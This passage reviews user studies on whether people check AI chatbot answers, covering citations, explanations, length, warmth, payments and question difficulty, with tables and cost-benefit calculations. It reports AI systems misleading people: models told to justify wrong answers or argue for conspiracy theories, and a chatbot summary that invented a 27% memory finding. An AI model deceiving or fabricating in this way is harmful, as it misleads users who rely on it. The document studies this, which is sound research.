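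The researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting material, so the experiment measures how well checks work rather than how often people make them. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, and with 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these. If $A$ is the share of all answers that they accepted, $a$ the share that they judged correctly and $m$ the share of wrong answers that they accepted, then

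$$m = \frac{A - a + 0.3}{0.6}.$$

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, but people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the model's explanation, compared with 26% with the full article and 19% with the passages. They were just as confident in their judgements with the explanation. Irons and colleagues confirm that people with explanations detected significantly fewer errors.

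These figures give two terms of the cost-benefit rule's threshold, $c/(dL)$, where $c$ is the time taken and $d$ is the share of wrong answers rejected. Dividing $c$ by $d$ gives about 62 seconds for the full article, 41 for the passages and 63 for the explanation. Checking is therefore worthwhile at about two-thirds as much doubt with the passages as with the full article. The explanation is the quickest to read, but people using it reject so few wrong answers that its threshold is about the same as the full article's.

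People shown the passages also rejected more right answers, about 16% against 9% for people with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain everything needed to confirm an answer. The problem was greater for answers that summarised several parts of the article. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the model's explanation, and accuracy with the passages fell in between.

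The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, and it only sometimes objected. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had good reason to give its opinion some weight. The experiment shows that a paragraph presented as a check can mislead people when it is written to defend the answer. It does not show that every AI check is unreliable, since a model instructed to look for errors might have done much better.

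A citation can also link to the calculation behind a number. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot for analysing visits to a website. Hovering over a number opens a panel that shows how it was calculated. For a claim that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchases, the panel shows that 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout. For such numbers, popular chatbots often show only the program code, which most people cannot read.

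Law and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 90 people each. When every claim was right, people rated the claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with code or with no explanation. Both results are what we would expect if people were checking the claims, but the ratings are opinions about accuracy and do not show how often people used the panels.

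### How good the links have to be

Links to accurate, relevant pages help people check answers more than they lull people into trusting them. In the trivia experiment, these links lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised it with right ones, and the experiment by Law and colleagues points to the same conclusion. But the benefit is modest. People still accepted 68% of Theta's wrong answers when they had links and no explanation, and most people never opened a link.

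The evidence on bad links comes from trust ratings, and it fits the reassurance prediction better. One dead link among good ones did not noticeably change people's trust, and in Ding and colleagues' experiment people looked at the addresses for only about one answer in ten. But trust ratings are a poor guide to what people would accept. Apart from the six-person pilot on hedges and sources, none of these experiments recorded whether people adopted wrong answers that came with bad links.

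The trivia figures allow a rough estimate of how much reassurance from unopened links would cancel the benefit of opening them. Opening good links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 4.4 points overall. If half of the links were useless to the people who opened them, the benefit would fall to 2.2 points. People left the links unopened on three-quarters of answers, so this benefit would disappear if unopened links made them about 3 points more likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations had a larger effect in the same experiment, raising agreement with wrong answers by 5 points. A chatbot with unreliable links could therefore leave its users worse off than one with no links, though the trivia experiment found no such reassurance among people who left good links unopened.

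In the browser-extension experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but those who visited more pages outside the chatbot were not more accurate. The researchers think the chatbot's answer had already shaped how people read those pages. Some participants used the chatbot to verify what they found instead of comparing several sources.

A link to a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake is probably worse than a dead link, which at least shows that something is wrong. The trivia experiment came close to testing this. The researchers asked Perplexity why each wrong answer was correct, but the pages it found still tended to contain accurate information. Someone who asks about a popular myth may instead get a link to a page that repeats it, and opening that page will make her more confident in the wrong answer.

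## Experiments on fluency, length, explanations and tone

Most people in the trivia experiment never opened a link, so they judged an answer mainly by its text. That can be hard to do when the text is well written. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a researcher asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper does not mention memory and contains no such figure. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own. He writes that the summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

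Many people conclude from cases like this that polished text makes readers less careful, whether or not it is accurate. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary polish and accuracy separately. One way would be to write a fluent and a clumsy version of the same chatbot conversation, each with and without false statements, and show them to readers who know the subject. Like Illingworth, these readers could spot an error without looking anything up, so the experiment would be better suited to studying error detection than checking. It would also leave out readers who don't know the subject, who are most at risk from a polished mistake.

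In practice, researchers have mostly varied something that tends to come with polish, such as length, an explanation or a friendly manner.

### Longer answers and readers' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge an AI's accuracy from its text alone. Their 301 American participants each saw 40 answers to trivia or difficult exam questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

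The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers' estimates did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on exam questions and 78% on trivia. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

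Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were, at least on the exam questions. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the estimates into bands and compares the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of estimates in band $m$, $N$ is the total number, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average estimate and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that were right. Suppose a reader rates 30 answers at about 90%, of which 55% are right, and 10 answers at about 55%, of which half are right. Her error is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 5, or about 28 points. The participants who judged GPT-3.5's exam answers had an error of about 29 points, and it was nearly the same whether or not they thought they knew the topic well.

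In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write long and short explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in the short explanations than in the version without an explanation, and most confident in the long ones.

Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, although they contain more reasons and so could have justified more trust. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers gave the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because in this experiment the researchers attached "I am sure"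 and "I am not sure" to answers regardless of how confident the model was.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already agreed, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate.

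This is because the participants had doubts but no way to resolve them. Across the exam questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the AI, which was right on 39% of those questions. Readers who know little about a subject therefore need a way to check an answer as well as a reason to doubt it.

The experiment measured confidence, and it is strong evidence that greater length lowers a reader's estimate $p$ of the chance of error, but it did not measure whether readers check less as a result. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers and, to remove the temptation, never asked them to answer the questions themselves.

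Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write such convincing explanations, though they tested neither. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

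In an earlier experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured whether people catch errors. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, they gave 80 people 20 claims each and asked whether each claim was true. The claims were hard to judge because people had written them to fool players in a game. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

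The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. A third saw ChatGPT's short explanation, based on the same paragraphs, of whether the claim was true. A fourth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

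| Help | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 20 verdicts in 100 are wrong (calculated) | Overall, if 5 in 100 are wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 74% | 78% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 77% | 84% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% | 70% | 72% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 78% | 85% |

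On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with the single explanation were right 35% of the time, less often than people who had no help. Because there were only two possible answers, they followed the wrong verdict the other 65% of the time. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people accepted 60% of the wrong answers that came with a model's explanation, a similar share.

Overall, people still judged about 74% of claims correctly with an explanation, compared with 73% with the paragraphs, and they took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. Based on the figures in the table, explanations give better results than the paragraphs if fewer than about 30% of the AI's verdicts are wrong. A reader who cares only about her average score should therefore prefer explanations from a good model, although she will miss more of its mistakes. If 20 of 100 verdicts were wrong, she would accept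 about 13 of them, while someone reading the paragraphs would misjudge about 9 of the same 20 claims.

People did not spend noticeably longer on claims with wrong explanations. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they relied on ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

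People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of such cases). In one example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx. Noticing contradictions also helped some people in the trivia experiment, but better models presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

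Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides removed much of their overreliance. But when ChatGPT's single verdict was right, people who saw two opposed explanations judged claims less accurately than people who saw only one (73% against 87%), because ChatGPT could argue well for either side. For example, when asked to support the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, it repeated the ranking as if Wikipedia had confirmed it. The opposing explanation correctly put him fifth. Readers could not tell which was right without a source.

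The group that had both the paragraphs and the explanation is the most informative about checking, because they had an AI answer with the evidence beside it. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the paragraphs alone, and most of those who rejected a wrong explanation gave the paragraphs as their reason, so they were evidently reading the evidence. Ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, though, so everyone must have been skimming. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, against 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With groups of 16, the gap could be chance. If it is real, the explanation led people to misjudge the evidence rather than skip it.

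Si and colleagues measured error detection and time, but did not record whether anyone looked beyond the page. People given an explanation were less confident in their judgements than people given the paragraphs, whether they were right or wrong, yet they still followed the explanation. This complicates the idea that explanations work by making people confident. In the explanation group, longer times went with lower accuracy, so extra time was not a sign of careful checking.

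In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a more recent model than GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT in 2023. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model substantially raised people's belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against, and arguing against was not consistently more effective. People who talked to the model that argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI.

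In the same experiments, arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. These results concern a model told to mislead, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are accidental. Costello and colleagues measured belief, so the study does not show whether anyone tried to check the arguments.

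### Conversational and polite chatbots

Chatbots are also friendlier than a search engine or a reference book, which might make people less suspicious. This effect is difficult to study in ordinary answers because tone, length and content vary together. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that Purdue University researchers found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, and that people still tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well-spoken. The answers were also wordier than those of human programmers, so politeness may be only part of the reason.

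In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People then rated the assistant's credibility.

People found the more conversational version more credible, even when its claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty style weakened the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot sense emotion. A conversational chatbot may therefore seem less cold but keep the reputation for objectivity that Sundar described in earlier work.

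The experiment also varied whether and how people could verify the answer. One group had no way to do so, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer before they could go on, and a fourth could press the button if they wished. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the study, reports that nearly half of the participants verified the answer when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button. The icon alone did not lower it, and permanent notices have also had little effect in other experiments.

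People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful from the start, as may the people who hovered over citations. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to press it, but the abstract describes a single effect for acting on the option, without separating the two groups. Every answer was false, so the experiment cannot show whether people press the button more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Lowering trust is useful for a false claim about ginger and cancer but harmful for good medical advice, so the tool needs to distinguish reliably between them.

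Nearly half is high compared with the trivia experiment, where people opened a link on 26% of answers. The difference is not surprising, since pressing a button takes a second, the answer was about health, and the button was a visible part of a product people were supposed to be testing. Pressing it is also a weaker check than opening a source, because the user relies on the same system to report the evidence accurately.

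Other results on manner conflict. In the browser-extension experiment, a warmer chatbot made people agree with more of its wrong answers. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) found that politeness made people less likely to fall for a chatbot's false answers when it helped them with a difficult quiz. This conflict is a reason to treat warmth, politeness and conversational style as separate causes rather than as a single "tone". A polite chatbot might, for instance, leave users freer to disagree with it.

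How an answer is written may also matter much less than who reads it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to assess claims about climate change and analysed the conversations. How credible people found the claims and answers depended mainly on the person, and was higher among those who accepted the scientific consensus, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. A positive tone and richer content were also associated with higher credibility, but Wang did not assign these at random, and people who wrote friendlier or more detailed questions may have received friendlier and more detailed replies. The study measured credibility and attitudes, not whether people checked the answers.

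### From seeming credible to going unchecked

The claim that polish makes people less careful assumes that polish makes an answer seem more likely to be right, and that people then check it less. Experiments support the first assumption well for length and reasonably well for a conversational style. The second is mostly an inference. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a framework for studying hallucinations, suggests that an authoritative style "may invite trust or shallow processing".

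The cost-benefit rule shows why the second step can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a short answer is wrong, but only a 10% chance that a longer one is, and that the $2.50 phone call catches an error 80% of the time. If $200 is at stake, the call is worth $32 after the short answer and $16 after the long one, so she should call either way. If $20 is at stake, the call is worth $3.20 or $1.60, so she should call only after the short answer. If $5 is at stake, she should not call after either. Greater credibility should therefore reduce checking only where the decision was already close, and the size of a change in trust is a poor guide to the size of any change in checking.

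Explanations are the only feature for which researchers have directly observed an effect on checking, and the effect may not come from greater credibility. People judging disputed claims opened fewer documents when an explanation quoted the evidence, and people who saw step-by-step scores clicked fewer links without clearly trusting the AI more. An explanation can evidently replace a check by giving people another way to address their doubts.

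None of these experiments showed that a longer, smoother or friendlier answer makes people check less. The browser-extension experiment included a warmer chatbot and recorded checking, and its researchers attribute the decision to check to characteristics of the user. Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random and gave some people an optional button, so they could have compared checking between styles, but the abstract reports how style affected credibility, not button use. That comparison would have reliably detected only a large difference. If the 477 people were spread evenly over the eight combinations of style and button, about 60 people had the optional button with each style. If half of one group pressed it, the other group's rate would have to fall to about a quarter to be reliably distinguishable.

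A firmer test of style would need larger groups, both right and wrong answers, and a count of searches or clicks. It should include right answers because the evidence on length suggests that polish reassures people equally about right and wrong answers. If so, polish would make people check less often without changing how well they pick out the wrong answers. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are wrong, someone who checks 30% of answers at random would check 6 of the wrong ones on average. If good writing lowered that rate to 20%, they would check 4.

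## Experiments on stakes, difficulty and surprising answers

Good writing can make any mistake harder to suspect, but believing a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than believing one about film trivia. Under the cost-benefit rule, higher stakes should lead people to check even answers they hardly doubt. Experimenters can't let participants take a wrong dose, so they usually create stakes by paying small sums for right answers.

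### Paying people to be right

Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026), in *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*, asked 1,843 people to judge whether health-related statements were true. The statements were not AI answers, but participants could look for evidence elsewhere, and the researchers estimated how hard they tried from indirect signs in their behaviour. Paying one group for accuracy did not increase either their checking or their accuracy.

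People who put more effort into checking judged the statements more accurately. Media professionals gained more from checking than laypeople did, and the results for medical professionals were inconsistent. The chance $d$ that a check reveals an error therefore seems to depend on skill at looking things up as well as knowledge of the subject.

Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, directly counted how often people checked news claims. They showed 662 Americans 18 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. About half could use a "Verify the news" button to see the correct verdict on up to nine claims. Everyone earned $3, and some people also earned $0.20 for each correct judgement. Among people with the button, those without the bonus checked 40.1% of the claims and those with it checked 38.8%. A $1 bonus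 in a later test did not raise checking either.

The limit of nine claims left little room for the bonus to increase checking. People already checked about seven for no extra money, presumably because they were curious or wanted to be right. Under the cost-benefit rule, the bonus should have mattered. People without the button were right about 54% of the time, so a $0.20 bonus made a click worth about 9 cents, and clicking took only a few seconds. Because of the limit, the result is weak evidence about whether money would persuade someone to spend five minutes on a search. In other research on social media posts, payment has increased the use of outside sources.

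People did not check false claims significantly more or less often than true ones. They also do not seem to have saved the button for claims they would otherwise have got wrong. Participants with the button and no bonus were right on 72.1% of all claims. If they always accepted the button's verdict, they were right on about 53% of the claims they did not check, almost exactly the rate of people who had no button. That rate would have been higher if they had saved the button for claims they were likely to misjudge.

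### Wrong advice and the option of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to an AI changes how readily people admit they don't know something. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong, so a fall in "I don't know" answers could not be a sensible response to good advice.

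The first two experiments involved no money. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The first explained the payment rule once, at the start, and asked people how confident they were in each answer. The second repeated the payment rule with every question and left out the confidence ratings. The third did the same but showed the AI's advice automatically instead of waiting for people to request it.

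| Experiment | Measure | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | Said "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | Answered correctly | 28% | 33% † | 10% | 17% † |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders (843) | Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% † | 2% | 8% † |
| | Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% † |
| Advice shown automatically, with payment reminders (853) | Said "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% † |
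| | Answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% † |

† Significantly different from the group with the same access to AI and no money.

Money made people somewhat more careful with the AI. When they had to request the advice, they did so on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. When the advice appeared automatically, twice as many of their answers were correct, so they must have rejected more of it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Money had a small effect with or without AI, while AI had a very large effect.

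The advice was occasionally right. The researchers had stored three of the model's replies to each question. They accepted "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle and "white" for the uniform, and one stored reply described a green turtle and another a white uniform with blue trim. A person who copied every reply would therefore have scored up to 11%. People who had AI and no money at stake got between 7% and 11% right, about what copying would produce.

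People who were shown the advice automatically and had money at stake still answered about 79% of the questions wrong, compared with 34% for people without AI. At those rates, the group shown the advice lost about 39 cents over the six questions, roughly what they were paid for taking part (£0.30), when they could have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time.

The confidence ratings may explain why the money had so little effect. People's average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, compared with 38 and 74 when money was at stake. The payment gave people more to lose but hardly changed how likely they thought they were to be wrong, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it or decline to give it.

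Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted other sources, so the extra correct answers among people with money at stake may have come from searches or from people trusting their own memory over the advice. All the questions were of one kind and the AI was nearly always wrong, so the effect may be a different size with a chatbot that is usually right.

### Payment combined with feedback

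Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger improvement with reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In one of the three experiments, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the payment nor the feedback.

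| Measure | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved puzzles on which the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given payment and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as people without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious of all advice. But they still followed the AI on more than half of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

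One reason for the larger improvement may be that people can check a puzzle in their heads. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can add up the prices and see that the total is wrong. This check is quick and reliable, like following the drawn path through a maze, so a little extra motivation helps a lot. But thinking harder will not tell you the colour of a uniform in a film you haven't seen.

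The feedback may have mattered more than the money. People who learned that they had just got a puzzle wrong by following the AI had a reason to doubt its next answer, so feedback raises $p$, while payment raises only $L$. The experiment can't separate the two effects because everyone who received one also received the other. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, and someone who writes down the wrong deadline for a rebate, for example, finds out weeks later, if at all.

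In another experiment, Shaw and Nave made thinking harder by giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the AI at least twice, the share of correct answers on puzzles where the AI was wrong was 20% without the time limit and 12% with it. This fits the cost-benefit rule, although the time limit also made people worse at solving puzzles without AI.

### Whether small payments can stand in for real stakes

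Most of these experiments pay so little that they are a poor test of what people do when a mistake could hurt them. Suppose a participant in the film experiments is about 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a one-minute web search would reveal a mistake 80% of the time. A right answer pays 20 cents more than a wrong one, so the search is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × $0.20, or 4 cents. If she values her time at $12 an hour, the search costs 20 cents, so the rule predicts that she won't search. If she doesn't, we learn nothing about what someone would do with $2,000 at stake, when the same search would be worth $400.

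Payments may also exaggerate the effect of stakes because experimenters tell people exactly what an error will cost, sometimes beside every question. A user who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gets no such information, and she may not realise how serious a mistake would be. The loss that matters in the rule is the one she has in mind when she reads the answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment only at the start, it did not make people significantly more willing to say "I don't know". It did when they repeated the explanation with every question, but they also dropped the confidence ratings between the two experiments.

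Situations with real stakes also differ in other ways that a payment does not reproduce. A worried patient may have a doctor to call, and a tax question may come with an official form that states the rule. These sources make checking easier as well as more valuable.

Bodishtianu and colleagues found some evidence on stakes other than money. People checked a news claim more often when they rated it as socially important or said they intended to discuss it with family or friends. Each step up the rating scale went with about 3 to 4 more checks per 100 claims. Personal interest in the claim made no significant difference. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people care about being wrong in front of others, a concern that a $0.20 bonus doesn't capture.

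### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues recorded in detail what people do when an AI answers questions of varying difficulty. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. For each participant, three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded each address they visited. They earned up to £0.10 per question.

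The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot said Asian elephants, whose later test became more famous. Another asked which country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the exact wording determined whether the relevant year was 2000 or 2009. Far fewer people got this question right than the others.

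This variety made almost no difference to checking. On each of the six questions, between 54% and 56% of participants visited an ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary). But participants differed greatly from one another. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some but not others.

A statistical model put figures on this. It estimated each person's odds of visiting an ordinary website on each question, and divided the variation that its other factors could not explain into a part due to the person, a part due to the question and chance. The variance between people was 28.5 and the variance between questions was 0.00. In this type of model, chance has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, so the share due to the person is

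$$\frac{28.5}{28.5 + 0.00 + 3.3} \approx 0.90.$$

About 90% of the remaining variation was therefore due to who the person was. The same calculation gives about 87% for visits to other AI sources and for messages to the chatbot. The estimate for questions is rough because there were only six, but the rates were nearly identical across them, which also suggests that the question made little difference.

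General trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People with more trust were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and somewhat more likely to ask the chatbot itself. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some people may have reported low trust because their searches had exposed the chatbot's mistakes. Knowing more terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did not predict checking, but people who knew more of them answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong.

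Checking was also no more common when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. When asked how they decided what to trust, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 visited them either for every question or for none. Some of that group may have varied their use of AI tools instead.

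Links in the answer do not seem to have helped much either. The chatbot always gave sources, but its links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. People who wanted to check ran their own searches, perhaps because the search button was directly below the chatbot.

People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from other differences between people rather than from consulting the tools.

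### How much room this leaves for features of the answer

If most people always check or never check, a hedge on a particular answer can affect only the others. Suppose a hedge doubled checking from 30% to 60% among the 54 people who sometimes checked and changed nothing among the rest. Checking in the whole group would rise by about 8 points, which an experiment with 90 people per group could easily miss. The trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues also had many people who never opened a source and some who always did. Such habits may partly explain why several experiments on hedges and links found little change in checking.

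But the habits may be less fixed than they look. All six questions were trivia with the same small reward, on the same page with the same search button, so participants could sensibly decide at the start how to handle them all. The same people might check more often if the question were about a drug dose, or less often if it were about a recipe. People who agree to install tracking software may also have unusual habits, and knowing they were tracked may have made some of them more diligent.

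The experiment also provides little evidence about features that apply to a whole system. Step-by-step confidence scores and written explanations reduced checking in the experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and Warren and colleagues. Participants in those experiments saw the same design on every answer, which may have changed the routine they settled into. Designers may therefore have more influence over how often people check than over which answers they check.

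Yazan and colleagues varied only one such feature, the chatbot's warmth. About half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with a cheerful offer of more help. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's answers, which kept the facts the same. Warmth did not significantly change how often people visited ordinary websites, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise.

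Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues conclude that it misleads people specifically when the chatbot is wrong and other sources contradict it. The evidence that the effect is limited to those cases is weak, because the odds of agreeing with right answers also nearly doubled, and that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. A simpler reading is that a warm tone made every answer a little more persuasive. Only seven participants mentioned the warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

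### Questions that seem too hard for the chatbot

After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot, and this was the only judgement about the question that predicted visits to ordinary websites. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating, about two points on a seven-point scale, raised the odds of a visit by about half. Someone with a 50% chance of checking would go up to 60%, while the chance would hardly change for someone who almost always or almost never checked.

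This supports the idea that difficulty increases checking when it makes people doubt the chatbot. However, people gave the rating after they had answered, so some may have decided that the question was hard for a chatbot only after searching and finding conflicting information.

Bodishtianu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their news experiment, where people rated how easy each claim was to judge for themselves. Each step towards "easy" went with about 10 fewer checks per 100 claims. Pressing the button to check took the same effort for every claim, so difficulty could raise doubt without making checking harder. Effort matters more when a hard question takes 20 minutes of reading to settle, but neither experiment tested that situation.

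Neither kind of difficulty rating predicted errors well. People who found the news claims easy to judge were hardly more accurate. In the browser-extension experiment, participants rated the question about internet access as one of the two easiest for the chatbot, although it was the hardest for chatbots. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected both its wrong and its right answers more often, and were slightly less accurate overall.

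### Answers that contradict what the reader believes

A surprising answer might direct checks better, because the surprise comes from the claim itself. The vigilance theory predicts that people check most when an answer contradicts a belief that they hold about as firmly as they trust the source. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are two possible deadlines, and a user gives a probability $b$ to Monday before she asks. She thinks the chatbot is right with probability $r$, whatever she believes herself. If it replies "Friday", the chance that it is wrong becomes

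$$q = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)\,r}.$$

If she trusts the chatbot 90% and was 60% sure of Monday, $q$ is about 14%, so she will probably accept Friday. If she was 90% sure of Monday, $q$ is 50%, and she can't tell which date is right. If she was 99% sure, $q$ is about 92%, so she will keep Monday. Checking helps most in the middle case, where she would otherwise be guessing. Moderate surprise should therefore prompt more checking than no surprise or extreme surprise.

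None of the experiments that logged how people check AI answers seems to have varied how far an answer contradicted the reader's beliefs. The film experiments come closest to showing what happens to weak beliefs. Without AI or money, people answered about 27% of the questions correctly, but with AI they got about 9% right, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice usually lowers a person's confidence when it conflicts with their own view, but here confidence rose.

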